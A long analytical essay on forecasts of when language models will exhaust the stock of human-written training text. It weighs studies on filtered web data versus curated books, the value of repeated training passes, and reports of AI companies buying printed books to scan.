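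A crossing in 2040 requires a forecast of computation at least a hundred times lower than the median that Epoch AI published for that year. The authors may have used a different version of the forecast. They wrote that their projection included scenarios in which spending on computation rises to as much as 1% of GDP, but the Epoch AI page they cited explicitly excludes any forecast of spending. Whatever the reason, 2040.5 is the least secure of the four medians, and the upper half of the well-known "2030 to 2050" range depends on it. The historical projection alone would have given a range that ends before 2040.

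### One paper, several dates

The abstract, the body and the conclusion of the paper word the forecasts differently.

| Part of the paper | High-quality text | All text |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "likely before 2026" | 2030–2050 |
| Key takeaways | 2023–2027 | 2030–2050 |
| Analysis | "almost surely" before 2027 | unlikely before 2030 or after 2060 |
| Discussion | likely by 2027 | 2030–2040 |
| Conclusion | by 2026 | 2030–2040 |

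The range up to 2060 in the analysis is wide partly because it covers images as well as text. The other differences look like loose rounding. For example, the range in the discussion and conclusion ends in 2040, which leaves out the later half of the computation-based projection, whose median is 2040.5.

The year readers remembered for high-quality text, 2026, is an outer bound. Both medians fall in 2024, and both 90% intervals end in 2025. Taken literally, the table gives a probability of more than 95% that the largest dataset would match the high-quality stock before 2026 if the trends continued, which is a much stronger claim than "likely" in the abstract.

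In 2024, Epoch AI described the old forecast as one of full use "by 2024", which follows the medians. The AI Index warning that Quach reported that spring also followed them. "By 2024" sounded more alarming than "before 2026", but it was closer to the paper's central estimate. Judging the forecast only by whether text ran out before 2026 allows more than a year beyond that estimate.

### What the authors doubted

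Villalobos and colleagues attributed about half of the improvement in language models over the previous four years to training on more data. If datasets stopped growing and nothing replaced that contribution, progress would slow. They listed several reasons this might not happen. Developers might learn to get the same performance from less text, or computation might grow more slowly than projected. Models trained on images and sound as well as text might transfer what they learn from one to another, which would in effect combine the stocks of each kind of data. They thought text generated by models could make the stock "virtually infinite" but were unsure how useful or expensive it would be.

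The paper also warned that the compute-optimal rule could be wrong, as an earlier version had been, but it described the earlier error incorrectly. According to a footnote, the 2020 rule called for five times as much data for every tenfold increase in computation, and the 2022 rule for only three times. The 2020 exponents actually imply about five times as many parameters and less than twice as much text. The correction therefore increased the projected demand for text, and a further correction could raise or lower it.

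Because of these doubts, Villalobos and colleagues put the chance of a serious slowdown by 2040 at only about 20%, even though they expected text to run out. The figure is the geometric mean of the answers in a poll of their team, which gives low answers more weight than an ordinary average does. Under the historical projection, datasets would very probably have reached the size of all existing text by 2040, so the team evidently expected developers to find a way around the shortage in most cases. They argued that unlabelled text had never been scarce before, so few people had tried hard to use it efficiently, and easy improvements probably remained.

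The 20% comes from an informal poll of a handful of colleagues, not from the paper's calculations. It is still the authors' only estimate of the outcome most readers cared about, and is much less dramatic than the exhaustion dates.

One remedy named in the 2022 paper was better automatic filtering of poor sources. There is so much text outside the high-quality stock that even a small yield would matter. If software could find good text in 1% of those words, and developers could get access to it, this would add about 7 trillion words, nearly doubling the high-quality stock and postponing its exhaustion by about 14 months at the historical rate of growth. A yield of 10% would postpone it by about four years.

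## Whether filtered web text can replace curated text

The 2022 limit on high-quality text disappears if a developer who runs out of books can train an equally good model on more web pages instead. Researchers have tested this by training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text.

### The evidence for curated sources in 2022

In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared three training datasets while planning BLOOM, a large multilingual model. The datasets were the Pile and two filtered versions of Common Crawl, C4 and OSCAR. The researchers trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 112 billion tokens from each dataset, then averaged each model's accuracy over 27 tasks, on which random guessing scores 33.3%.

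The Pile model scored 42.79%, the C4 model 42.77% and the OSCAR model 41.72%. Le Scao and colleagues concluded that a mixture with curated sources works better than Common Crawl alone, but their figures support this only against OSCAR. The Pile model's lead over the C4 model was 0.02 points, which is negligible next to the 0.67 points it gained from training on 300 billion tokens instead of 112 billion. C4 and OSCAR both come from Common Crawl, yet their models' scores differ by more than a point, so the quality of the filtering mattered more here than the presence of books and papers.

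### RefinedWeb

Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) posed a stronger challenge to curated text in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. The team, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the company LightOn, was building a dataset for the Falcon language models. They cited the 2022 forecast as a reason to look beyond curated sources, and set out to show that carefully cleaned web text could be good enough on its own.

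The team started from raw web pages because the plain-text versions that Common Crawl supplies include menus and advertisements. They removed adult and fraudulent sites using a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in web addresses. They then extracted the main text of each page and used a classifier to discard pages that were not in English. These steps left 48% of the documents, and most of those removed were not in English.

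Rules taken largely from DeepMind's pipeline for MassiveText then removed pages with too much repetition, an unusual length or too many symbols. Another rule deleted stray lines such as navigation buttons and like counts, and removed the whole page if those lines made up more than 5% of it. That left 23% of the documents.

Removing duplicates roughly halved the text again. A method called MinHash computes a set of numbers from the short word sequences in each page, and pages with similar numbers are probably near-copies. The team also cut any passage of more than 50 tokens that appeared word for word elsewhere. In all, the pipeline removed nearly 90% of the documents. The remaining 5 trillion tokens are about 4 trillion words, close to the 2022 paper's figure of 4.5 trillion for all high-quality web text.

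None of these steps selected pages because they resembled books or Wikipedia. The team also excluded Wikipedia, arXiv and similar sites, since they expected developers to add those sources separately.

The main comparison used models with 1 billion parameters trained on 27 billion tokens, and models with 3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion. The scores are average accuracy on six tasks that test common sense, reading and school science.

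| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| English web pages before quality filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The same pages after filtering | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb (filtered, without duplicates) | 56.2% | 59.8% |

RefinedWeb beat the Pile by 2.8 points with the smaller model and 1.9 with the larger. Much of that gap reflects how clean the two datasets were. When Penedo and colleagues ran the Pile through their own filters and duplicate removal, they discarded 66% of it, and the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, closing almost two thirds of the gap. They first had to adjust the rules, which would otherwise have removed books and code.

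C4 also beat the Pile here, by about two points, although the two had tied in the BLOOM team's test. The groups used different tasks and amounts of training, so a lead of a point or two may not hold on another benchmark.

The team then trained models with 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb. These matched GPT-3 models of similar size and beat the public models trained on the Pile. As a control for the smaller model, the team trained a model on the Pile with the same code. It compared the larger model only with models that other groups had trained in their own ways.

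The institute trained its own products, the Falcon models, on a mix of 84% web text and 16% curated text, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

### A method that chose more web text

RefinedWeb was an all-or-nothing test. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, looked for the best proportions of each source, using a method that needs no benchmark scores. They first trained a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture. They then trained a second model of the same size and adjusted the mixture as it learned, using the gap between the two models on each source:

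excess loss = loss of the second model − loss of the reference model

new share ∝ old share × e^(excess loss)

A source gains weight while the second model still predicts it much worse than the reference model. If both models predict a source poorly, perhaps because it is close to random, the gap between their losses is small and the source gains little weight. Xie and colleagues averaged each source's weight over the whole run and used the averages to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

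On the Pile, the method moved most of the weight to web pages. The table shows the combined share of the collections in each group. The starting shares differ from the Pile's published proportions because the researchers measured them in tokens.

| Source | Default share | Chosen share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 24% | 71% |
| Scientific papers and abstracts | 30% | 5% |
| Books | 9% | 4% |
| Wikipedia | 9% | 7% |
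| Code | 4% | 2% |

With the new mixture, the large model's accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it reached its old accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. It also predicted text from every source in the Pile better, including those it saw less of. Xie and colleagues suggest that some sources are so predictable, or so unpredictable, that a model learns what it can from a small sample, while varied text improves its predictions across all sources.

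This is good evidence that the Pile contained too little web text, but weaker evidence that books have little value, because the outcome depended on the dataset and on the size of the small models. On the data for Google's GLaM model, the method gave 17% books and 51% filtered web pages, compared with 20% and 42% from Google's own tuning. When Xie and colleagues repeated the Pile experiment with small models of 1 billion parameters, most of the added weight went to pages linked from Reddit instead of general web pages. Readers had selected those pages, so they would fall into the 2022 paper's high-quality category.

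### Adding curated text to better web text

The most informative test of the split is *DataComp-LM*, in which Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) fixed the model design and training procedure and varied only the text. They provided a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and scored each model on up to 53 tasks. Their main score averages 22 of these tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

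They first compared existing datasets by training models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. RefinedWeb scored 36.9. RedPajama and Dolma, which add sources such as Wikipedia to their web pages, scored 35.3 and 35.0. But the datasets also differ in how their text was extracted, because RedPajama and Dolma use the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. In a separate test with smaller models, better text extraction raised scores by at least 2.5 points, which is more than RefinedWeb's lead over either dataset.

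Li and colleagues then built a better web dataset, DCLM-Baseline. They trained a simple classifier to recognise examples of instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain terms, and kept the highest-scoring tenth of pages. A model trained on the pages this classifier chose scored 41.0, against 37.5 when the classifier was trained on Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, as for GPT-3. Pages that resemble curated text were therefore not the most useful on the web, at least for these benchmarks. The benchmarks consist largely of questions, which may favour a filter that looks for answers. Removing copied test questions for two of the benchmarks did not lower the scores, so copying does not explain the result.

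The researchers then tested a mixture, replacing a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers, code and posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens.

| Web text | Alone | With a third from other sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
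| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

Mixing in the other sources helped less as the web text improved, and it hurt with the best web text. Filtering had a much larger effect than mixing. Moving from RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline added 6 points, over four times as much as adding the other sources to RefinedWeb.

The web text may have had an advantage because only it had gone through the new classifier. Li and colleagues therefore applied the classifier to the other sources too, and added the best-scoring parts of each to DCLM-Baseline separately. DCLM-Baseline alone scored 31.7, compared with 31.5 when filtered arXiv papers were added, 31.0 with Wikipedia, 30.6 with books and 30.0 with code. The differences for papers and Wikipedia are too small to mean much, since DCLM-Baseline alone scored 31.1 in the other experiment. The researchers acknowledge that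 they did not study variation between runs enough.

In both experiments, each curated document replaced an excellent web page. A developer who has already used the best web pages must instead choose between a book and a mediocre page, and the results for C4 and RefinedWeb suggest that the book would then be worth including. These experiments therefore support counting books and good web pages as one stock, but give no reason to leave the books out.

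Other results in *DataComp-LM* undermine the 2022 paper's idea that human approval identifies good training text. Sixteen AI students and professors judged about 500 web pages, and the filters that agreed with them most did not produce the best models. One filter matched their judgments much better than the winning type of classifier did, but its model scored about 28.5, while several classifiers of that type produced models that scored more than 31. Selecting pages from sites that many other sites link to was also worse than taking a random sample. Li and colleagues suspect that human curators choose text with too little variety.

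### How much good web text is distinct

If web pages can replace books, the size of the stock depends on how many good pages exist. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) processed 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than the high-quality stock estimated in 2022. The dataset contains no separately collected books or papers, and models trained on it did better than models trained on other open datasets.

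However, the snapshots overlap, and the FineWeb team first removed duplicates only within each snapshot. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on a sample of them performed as well as models trained on RefinedWeb. When the team instead removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and the resulting model did far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that remained was worse than the 90% removed. Pages worth keeping probably stay online for years and appear in many snapshots, so removing duplicates across snapshots deletes them from the older ones but leaves the spam.

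DCLM-Baseline contains even more repetition. Li and colleagues found that a MinHash search across the whole dataset would remove 85% of its documents. Much of the text in both datasets is repeated, and their good results come partly from training on some pages several times. 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb therefore cannot simply replace 15 trillion distinct tokens of other text in the forecasts.

### What tests on small models can miss

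Nearly all these comparisons use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and compare their average scores on English benchmarks. Models this small are still useful for ranking web filters. Across ten ways of preparing data, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the scores of models with 1.4 billion parameters and those of models with 7 billion.

However, a small model can't show an effect on tasks it has not begun to learn. In the test that added filtered books, papers and Wikipedia, all the models scored between 24.4% and 26.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The experiment therefore could not have detected whether books or papers help models learn the knowledge MMLU measures.

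Larger experiments often don't test whether filtered web text can replace curated text. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares web datasets by training models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, but 27% of every training mixture is the same code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia. The comparison shows which web text works best alongside those sources, but not how well models would perform without them.

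The tests also don't measure the value of long documents. In a large sample of web pages that Li and colleagues filtered with RefinedWeb's filters, the average page had 883 tokens, and half had fewer than 451. The BLOOM and FineWeb teams trained their test models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and Xie and colleagues used 1,024. Even at 2,048 tokens, an average-length book in MassiveText is split into 68 separate sequences, so the model can't learn how an early chapter relates to a late one.

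### Experiments with books and newspapers

Research on models that read long texts does find a benefit from books. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models predicted text less well when Books3, the Pile's collection of modern books, was left out of a later stage of training that extends how much text a model can read at once. The paper attributes the benefit to the books' well-structured, expert writing, but their length is an equally plausible cause. One of the three test collections also consists of books, which gives models trained on books an advantage.

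*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) separates kinds of books. The study added different sets of Norwegian text to a base model's training and measured the average change in performance:

| Added text | Change |
|---|---|
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Fiction books | −1.40% |

Newspapers account for nearly all of the combined gain. Fiction lowered the average but made the model's writing more varied, a quality that most of the English benchmarks above do not measure. Norwegian has far less web text than English, so developers have fewer good pages to use instead of books and newspapers.

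A third approach makes a trained model forget one source at a time. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model scored 46.7% on a common-sense test after unlearning books, against 57.4% after unlearning C4 and 64.0% after unlearning economics text. These scores may overstate the importance of books, because the procedure also does a lot of damage to unrelated abilities. On a reading task, the model scored 32% after unlearning arXiv papers and under 2% after unlearning code in the programming language C, which has little to do with reading news stories.

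### Curated text at the end of training

Specialised sources give the clearest gains when they are used late in training. In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, enough for it to score above chance on MMLU. For the last fifth of the run, they raised the share of specialised sources such as Wikipedia from 7% to 35% and the share of code from 22% to 35%, and dropped the less carefully filtered web text, which had made up 34%.

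They also tried the change for only the last tenth of training, once with mathematical text and once without it.

| Test | No change | Last 20% | Last 10% | Last 10%, no mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.7% | 42.6% | 43.2% | 29.7% |
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 23.0% | 20.5% | 11.4% |
| Programming | 17.2% | 23.4% | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Reading comprehension | 37.0% | 45.5% | 43.4% | 26.5% |

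The gain of about 7 points on MMLU is larger than most of the differences between datasets described so far, but it depends on the mathematical text. Without that text, the other specialised sources and extra code produced worse results than no change on everything in the table except programming. The experiment therefore shows the value of mathematical text but gives little support to curated sources in general.

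Blakeney and colleagues do not recommend the late mixture for a whole run. The MMLU score was highest when they used it for the last 10% of training, and the average over all their tasks was highest at 20%. Using it for longer kept improving mathematics and programming but reduced general ability. The last 20% of training included only 70 billion tokens of specialised text, less than 1% of the high-quality stock in the 2022 paper. A developer who uses such text this way needs far less of it than the old proportions would require.

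The benefit may also shrink in very large models. *HLAT* (2024) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model improved by 10% in mathematics and 5% in coding during a final training stage with more mathematics, code and reference text. It also cites Meta's finding that a similar change helped the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with mathematics but did little for the 405-billion-parameter version.

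Developers can also separate high-quality from low-quality text within web data. In one example from *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, the recipe discards the worst 40% of web pages and repeats the best 5% seven times.

### Buying books to scan

Developers have gone to considerable trouble to get more books. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a secret programme called Project Panama. It spent tens of millions of dollars in a year on millions of printed books, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), a Chinese article on the bulk buying of old books that draws on court documents and earlier reporting. Workers cut off the spines, scanned the pages at high speed and sent the remains for recycling. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use under American copyright law, but that downloading millions of pirated books was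 not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

The ruling made buying books a safer way to obtain them, and a trade has since developed. In July 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that AI companies were buying used books through ISBNdb, a book database firm, in orders of 1,000 to 1 million. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) summarises the firm's pitch to AI laboratories for books printed before 2022, which cannot contain text written by the chatbots whose output has since spread across the web. In August, *Amazon Is Reportedly Buying and Destroying Books to Feed Its AI* (Gonzales, 2026) named Amazon as another reported buyer.

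Other evidence is circumstantial. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026) relays a New York Times report from December about sellers in several countries. One seller's online orders rose from about three a day to dozens. The buyers are often unidentified, and the sellers only suspect that AI companies are behind the orders.

These purchases show that developers value books, though not necessarily for better writing. According to 钛媒体, the orders mixed novels with textbooks and showed no preference for any subject, genre or author. A buyer looking for the best prose or the most useful facts would presumably be more selective. Buying indiscriminately makes more sense for a company that wants text it does not already have, that has a clear legal history, and that was certainly written by people.

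The purchases also show that the supply of digital books can grow, though by a modest amount. Suppliers' proposals for Project Panama covered 500,000 to 2 million books. At 100,000 words each, 2 million books would contain about 0.25 trillion tokens, less than 2% of FineWeb's total.

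## How much repeated text is worth

A developer short of good text can turn to filtered web pages or train again on the text it already has. Villalobos and colleagues counted each text only once in their 2022 forecast, as if training on it again had no value.

That matched how developers worked at the time. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) noted in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that most earlier large models had been trained on their data only once, and that some researchers advised against reusing it. In a 2022 experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times significantly worsened performance. The main exception to single-pass training was Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, which Meta trained for 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens. Galactica kept improving throughout, but there was no comparison model trained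 once on four times as much text, so nobody could tell how much the repeats were worth compared with new text.

### Four passes cost little

Muennighoff and colleagues made the missing comparison, citing the 2022 forecast as a reason. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens including repeats. All the text for the main experiments came from C4.

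One group of experiments fixed the model's size and the number of tokens it processed, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. A model given a quarter of the text therefore made four passes over it. Another group fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the number of passes and parameters. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, which limited the effect of differences in content.

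A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens. For models with 4.2 billion parameters, scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly up to about four passes, and then began to drop.

To put a value on repeated text, they assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up all the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

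D' = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. D' is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect in a single pass. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. Its fitted value was 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

Four passes over 10 trillion tokens means three repeats:

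D' = 10 + 10 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) = 37.3 trillion

The model processes 40 trillion tokens and learns about as much as it would from 37 trillion fresh ones. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Passes over 10 trillion tokens | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Value of the last pass, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 trillion | 19.7 trillion | 97% |
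| 4 | 40 trillion | 37.3 trillion | 85% |
| 8 | 80 trillion | 66 trillion | 66% |
| 16 | 160 trillion | 106 trillion | 39% |
| 32 | 320 trillion | 143 trillion | 14% |
| 64 | 640 trillion | 161 trillion | 2% |

D' never exceeds U(1 + R*), or 164 trillion tokens in this example, however many passes the model makes. Getting close to that limit takes a lot of computation. Sixty-four passes take 16 times as much computation as four but yield a little over four times as much effective text.

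The effect on the model is smaller still. For a model with 510 billion parameters, the size the formula treats as optimal for one pass over 10 trillion tokens, going from four passes to 64 lowers the loss by about 0.01, and the formula's minimum loss is 1.87. Making the model 16 times larger and keeping to four passes takes the same compute and lowers the loss by nearly twice as much. These figures extrapolate far beyond the models Muennighoff and colleagues trained, so only the comparison between them is very informative.

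In their experiments with 100 million unique tokens, the lowest loss came from extreme repetition, with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes over the data as a compute-optimal single pass would use. But that took about 7,000 times as much computation. A developer whose largest training run already strains its budget can't increase computation by that much.

The ceiling may also be too optimistic. The formula assumes that repeats at worst add nothing, though they can make a model worse. When Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it, they therefore left out runs that too many passes or parameters had visibly harmed. They noted that it badly underestimates the loss of models trained for 44 passes, which got worse partway through training.

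### When repetition does harm

Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in the same month. They trained T5 models, which learn to fill in missing stretches of text, on about 34 billion tokens from C4 read once, 537 million read 64 times, or 134 million read 256 times, so each model processed the same total. Repetition worsened performance, especially for larger models. The largest model did worse with 134 million tokens than the next largest did with 537 million.

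The two studies conflict less than their conclusions seem to, because Xue and colleagues' main comparison went straight from one pass to 64. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, even 256 passes over 134 million tokens are worth only about 2.2 billion fresh tokens, a fifteenth of what the single-pass model received. The model trained on repeated text would therefore have fallen well behind even if the repetition had done no harm.

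Xue and colleagues also found that the damage depends more on the number of parameters than on the amount of computation. Mixture-of-experts models, which have many parameters relative to the computation they use, were especially vulnerable. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced the damage but needed careful tuning in larger models.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, offer an explanation that covers both results. They compared repeated runs with runs of the same size on fresh text, and found that the added loss depends on one quantity:

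z = R × N/U

Here R is the number of repeats, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The added loss is roughly proportional to z. A compute-optimal run that makes four passes has five unique tokens per parameter and three repeats, so z is 0.6 and the added loss is tiny. For Xue and colleagues' largest model and smallest dataset, z is around 5,000.

This also explains why there is no single safe number of passes. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more web text, the best number stayed close to four.

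Their measurements suggest that repeated text is worth less than the 2023 formula predicts. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. But the average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

In one set of the paper's experiments, the repeats in four passes were worth 59% to 81% as much as fresh text, while the formula gives 91%. At those rates, four passes over 10 trillion tokens would be worth 28 to 34 trillion fresh tokens, rather than the formula's 37 trillion. The low end comes from a model with only one unique token per parameter, so it is probably too pessimistic for ordinary training.

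### Training methods that get more from repeats

Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, which continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes individual texts harder to memorise. Other groups have found that weight decay matters a great deal when text is repeated.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) added an overfitting penalty to the compute-optimal formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the same quantity z. The new formula fitted both the paper's results and Muennighoff and colleagues' own data better than the 2023 formula did. Weight decay at ten times the standard setting reduced the penalty by about 70%.

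They then trained the model that each formula gave as best for a given budget. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the 2023 formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, which had a perplexity of 19.34. The new formula gave one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which had a better perplexity of 17.73. Muennighoff and colleagues had given nearly the opposite advice, to put slightly more of any extra computation into passes than into parameters. If the newer advice holds for large models, developers have even less reason to approach the old ceiling.

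Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get when text is limited but computation is not. With 200 million tokens and ordinary settings, adding more passes over the text or more parameters eventually increased the loss. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With this stronger weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew, and the researchers estimated that the best possible model would match one trained the ordinary way on 2.29 times as much text.

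Training several models separately and averaging their predictions raised the estimated gain to 5.17 times. That figure assumes an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, but five models that were actually trained, with 1.4 billion parameters each, reached 3.75 times. Running several models for every answer takes a lot of computation, so Kim and colleagues also trained a single small model on text generated by a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit of combining models.

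*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that random masking during training gives a smaller gain, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

These multiples can't be applied directly to trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues tested datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated, and the experiments by Lovelace's group and by Chai and Xiong used models of up to about 2 billion parameters. The evidence for a handful of passes extends to larger models, but these are still far smaller than the largest in use.

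### Repeating the best documents more often

Developers can repeat some text more than the rest. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared RefinedWeb-style text with DCLM-Baseline, the best-scoring tenth of that text. Ten passes over the best tenth produced better models than one pass over the whole, provided that the researchers increased the weight decay.

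The largest models tested had 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on 252 billion tokens. Training with one pass over text from DCLM-Baseline gave an average score of 0.550 on 22 tasks. Ten passes over a tenth as much text from the same dataset gave 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 when weight decay was doubled. Repetition lowered scores, but using better text raised them by more.

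Fang and colleagues then varied how often each document appeared. When they selected 138 billion tokens from a pool of 3.8 trillion, repeats did not help. One copy of each of the best documents scored 46.1, and up to four copies, with more for better documents, scored 46.0. They also tried starting from only 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates. Repeating the selected documents about three times each scored 40.4, as did taking five copies of the very best. Giving better documents more copies, up to five, scored 41.2. This small gain suggests that unequal repetition becomes useful once good text is scarce. Olmo 3's recipe applies the same idea by repeating the best web pages.

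A small dataset can usefully be repeated more times when it is mixed with other text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of a small dataset and plentiful fresh text, such as a limited amount of German with English web pages. The best number of passes over the small dataset reached 15 to 20, because the fresh text slowed overfitting. The researchers tested the models, which had at most 805 million parameters, on text like the small dataset, so the result concerns learning a scarce subject or language more than general ability.

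Even when the best text is only part of a mixture, it can run out and have to be repeated. Sedova and colleagues treated the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of a web dataset as the scarce part. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens, so if it made up a tenth of a 30-billion-token run, a model would read it about 115 times. By the end of runs that long, the best mixture using the top 10% had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. In runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, the top 5% was best. The more computation a developer has, the more useful it becomes to add slightly worse text instead of repeating the best text again.

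### Why repetition does not remove the split

In the 2023 formula, the multiplier depends on the number of passes, not on the size of the stock. Four passes multiply both the high-quality stock and the stock of all text by about 3.7, so the stock of all text remains about 80 times the size of the high-quality stock.

Both exhaustion dates therefore move by the same amount. A multiplier of 3.7 equals 1.9 doublings, which take two and a half years at the historical growth rate in the 2022 paper. The median date for high-quality text moves from mid-2024 to about the start of 2027, and the date for all text moves from 2032 to about late 2034.

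Under the compute-optimal rule, parameters grow in proportion to text, so the ratio of parameters to unique text (N/U) is the same at the limits of the smaller and larger stocks, and four passes do about the same harm at both. Chai and Xiong's results seem to complicate this, because a given model loses more by repeating a small dataset than a large one, but a developer who reached the limit of the larger stock would be training a much larger model.

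There is little sign that high-quality text stays useful through more repetitions than low-quality text, so there is little reason to think repetition favours the high-quality stock. Xue and colleagues trained on a small part of Wikipedia for 256 passes and did the same with C4. Compared with training on much more text from the same source, scores on a reading test fell by 2.3 points for Wikipedia and 1.9 for C4. Fang and colleagues likewise found that better web datasets were no more repeatable than worse ones.

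Chai and Xiong did find differences between sources, but these don't follow the 2022 division. In models with 59 million parameters, code had become clearly worse for training by 16 passes and books had not, though both belonged to the high-quality stock. More predictable text generally became worse for training after fewer repetitions, whatever its quality.

Repeating text effectively makes each stock several times larger, which delays the date the 2022 forecast gave for running out of high-quality text, but the case for merging the two stocks has to come from the evidence that filtered web text can replace curated text. Fang and colleagues' experiment even gives a reason to keep distinguishing good text from the rest, since ten passes over the best tenth beat one pass over everything. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues counted repetition separately from the merger, crediting it with a factor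 of 2 to 5.

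## How the 2024 revision built a single stock

The 2024 paper starts from web pages instead of the contents of training datasets. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text Google lists, reduced it to the share good enough for training, and enlarged the result to allow for repeated passes:

effective stock = pages × tokens per page × usable share × value of repetition

The paper estimates the stock at about 400 trillion tokens, while the authors' summary puts it "on the order of 300 trillion", with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The difference matters little because training datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year in the paper. By a hand calculation, doubling the stock would delay the date when datasets reach its size by about nine and a half months, and raising it from 300 to 400 trillion tokens would delay that date by about four months.

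### Counting the pages

The researchers inferred the number of pages in Google's index from search results, a method that van den Bosch and colleagues had published in 2016. They measured how common each word is in RefinedWeb, the filtered web dataset made for the Falcon models. They chose 100 words, from rare to common, and looked up how many results Google reports for each. For example, if a word appears on 1% of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results for it, the index has about 250 billion pages.

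The 100 estimates have a median of 250 billion pages and a mean of 330 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A 2024 article that the paper cites gives the index's size as 400 billion documents, well inside that interval.

The result counts come from Google's service for programmers, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. Using the ordinary page's counts would halve the estimated stock. The estimate also depends on how much of the web is in English, because RefinedWeb contains only English pages. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are English, but according to a survey of languages online, English makes up only around 20% of web content. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the lower share would multiply their estimate by 2.25, which they considered too little to change their conclusions. By a hand calculation, an increase of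 that size would postpone the exhaustion date by about 11 months.

At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median is higher, at 510 trillion, probably because it comes from combining whole distributions instead of single values. The range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The same multiplication gives 131 trillion tokens for Common Crawl's 75 billion distinct web addresses, close to the paper's figure of 130 trillion.

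### The usable share

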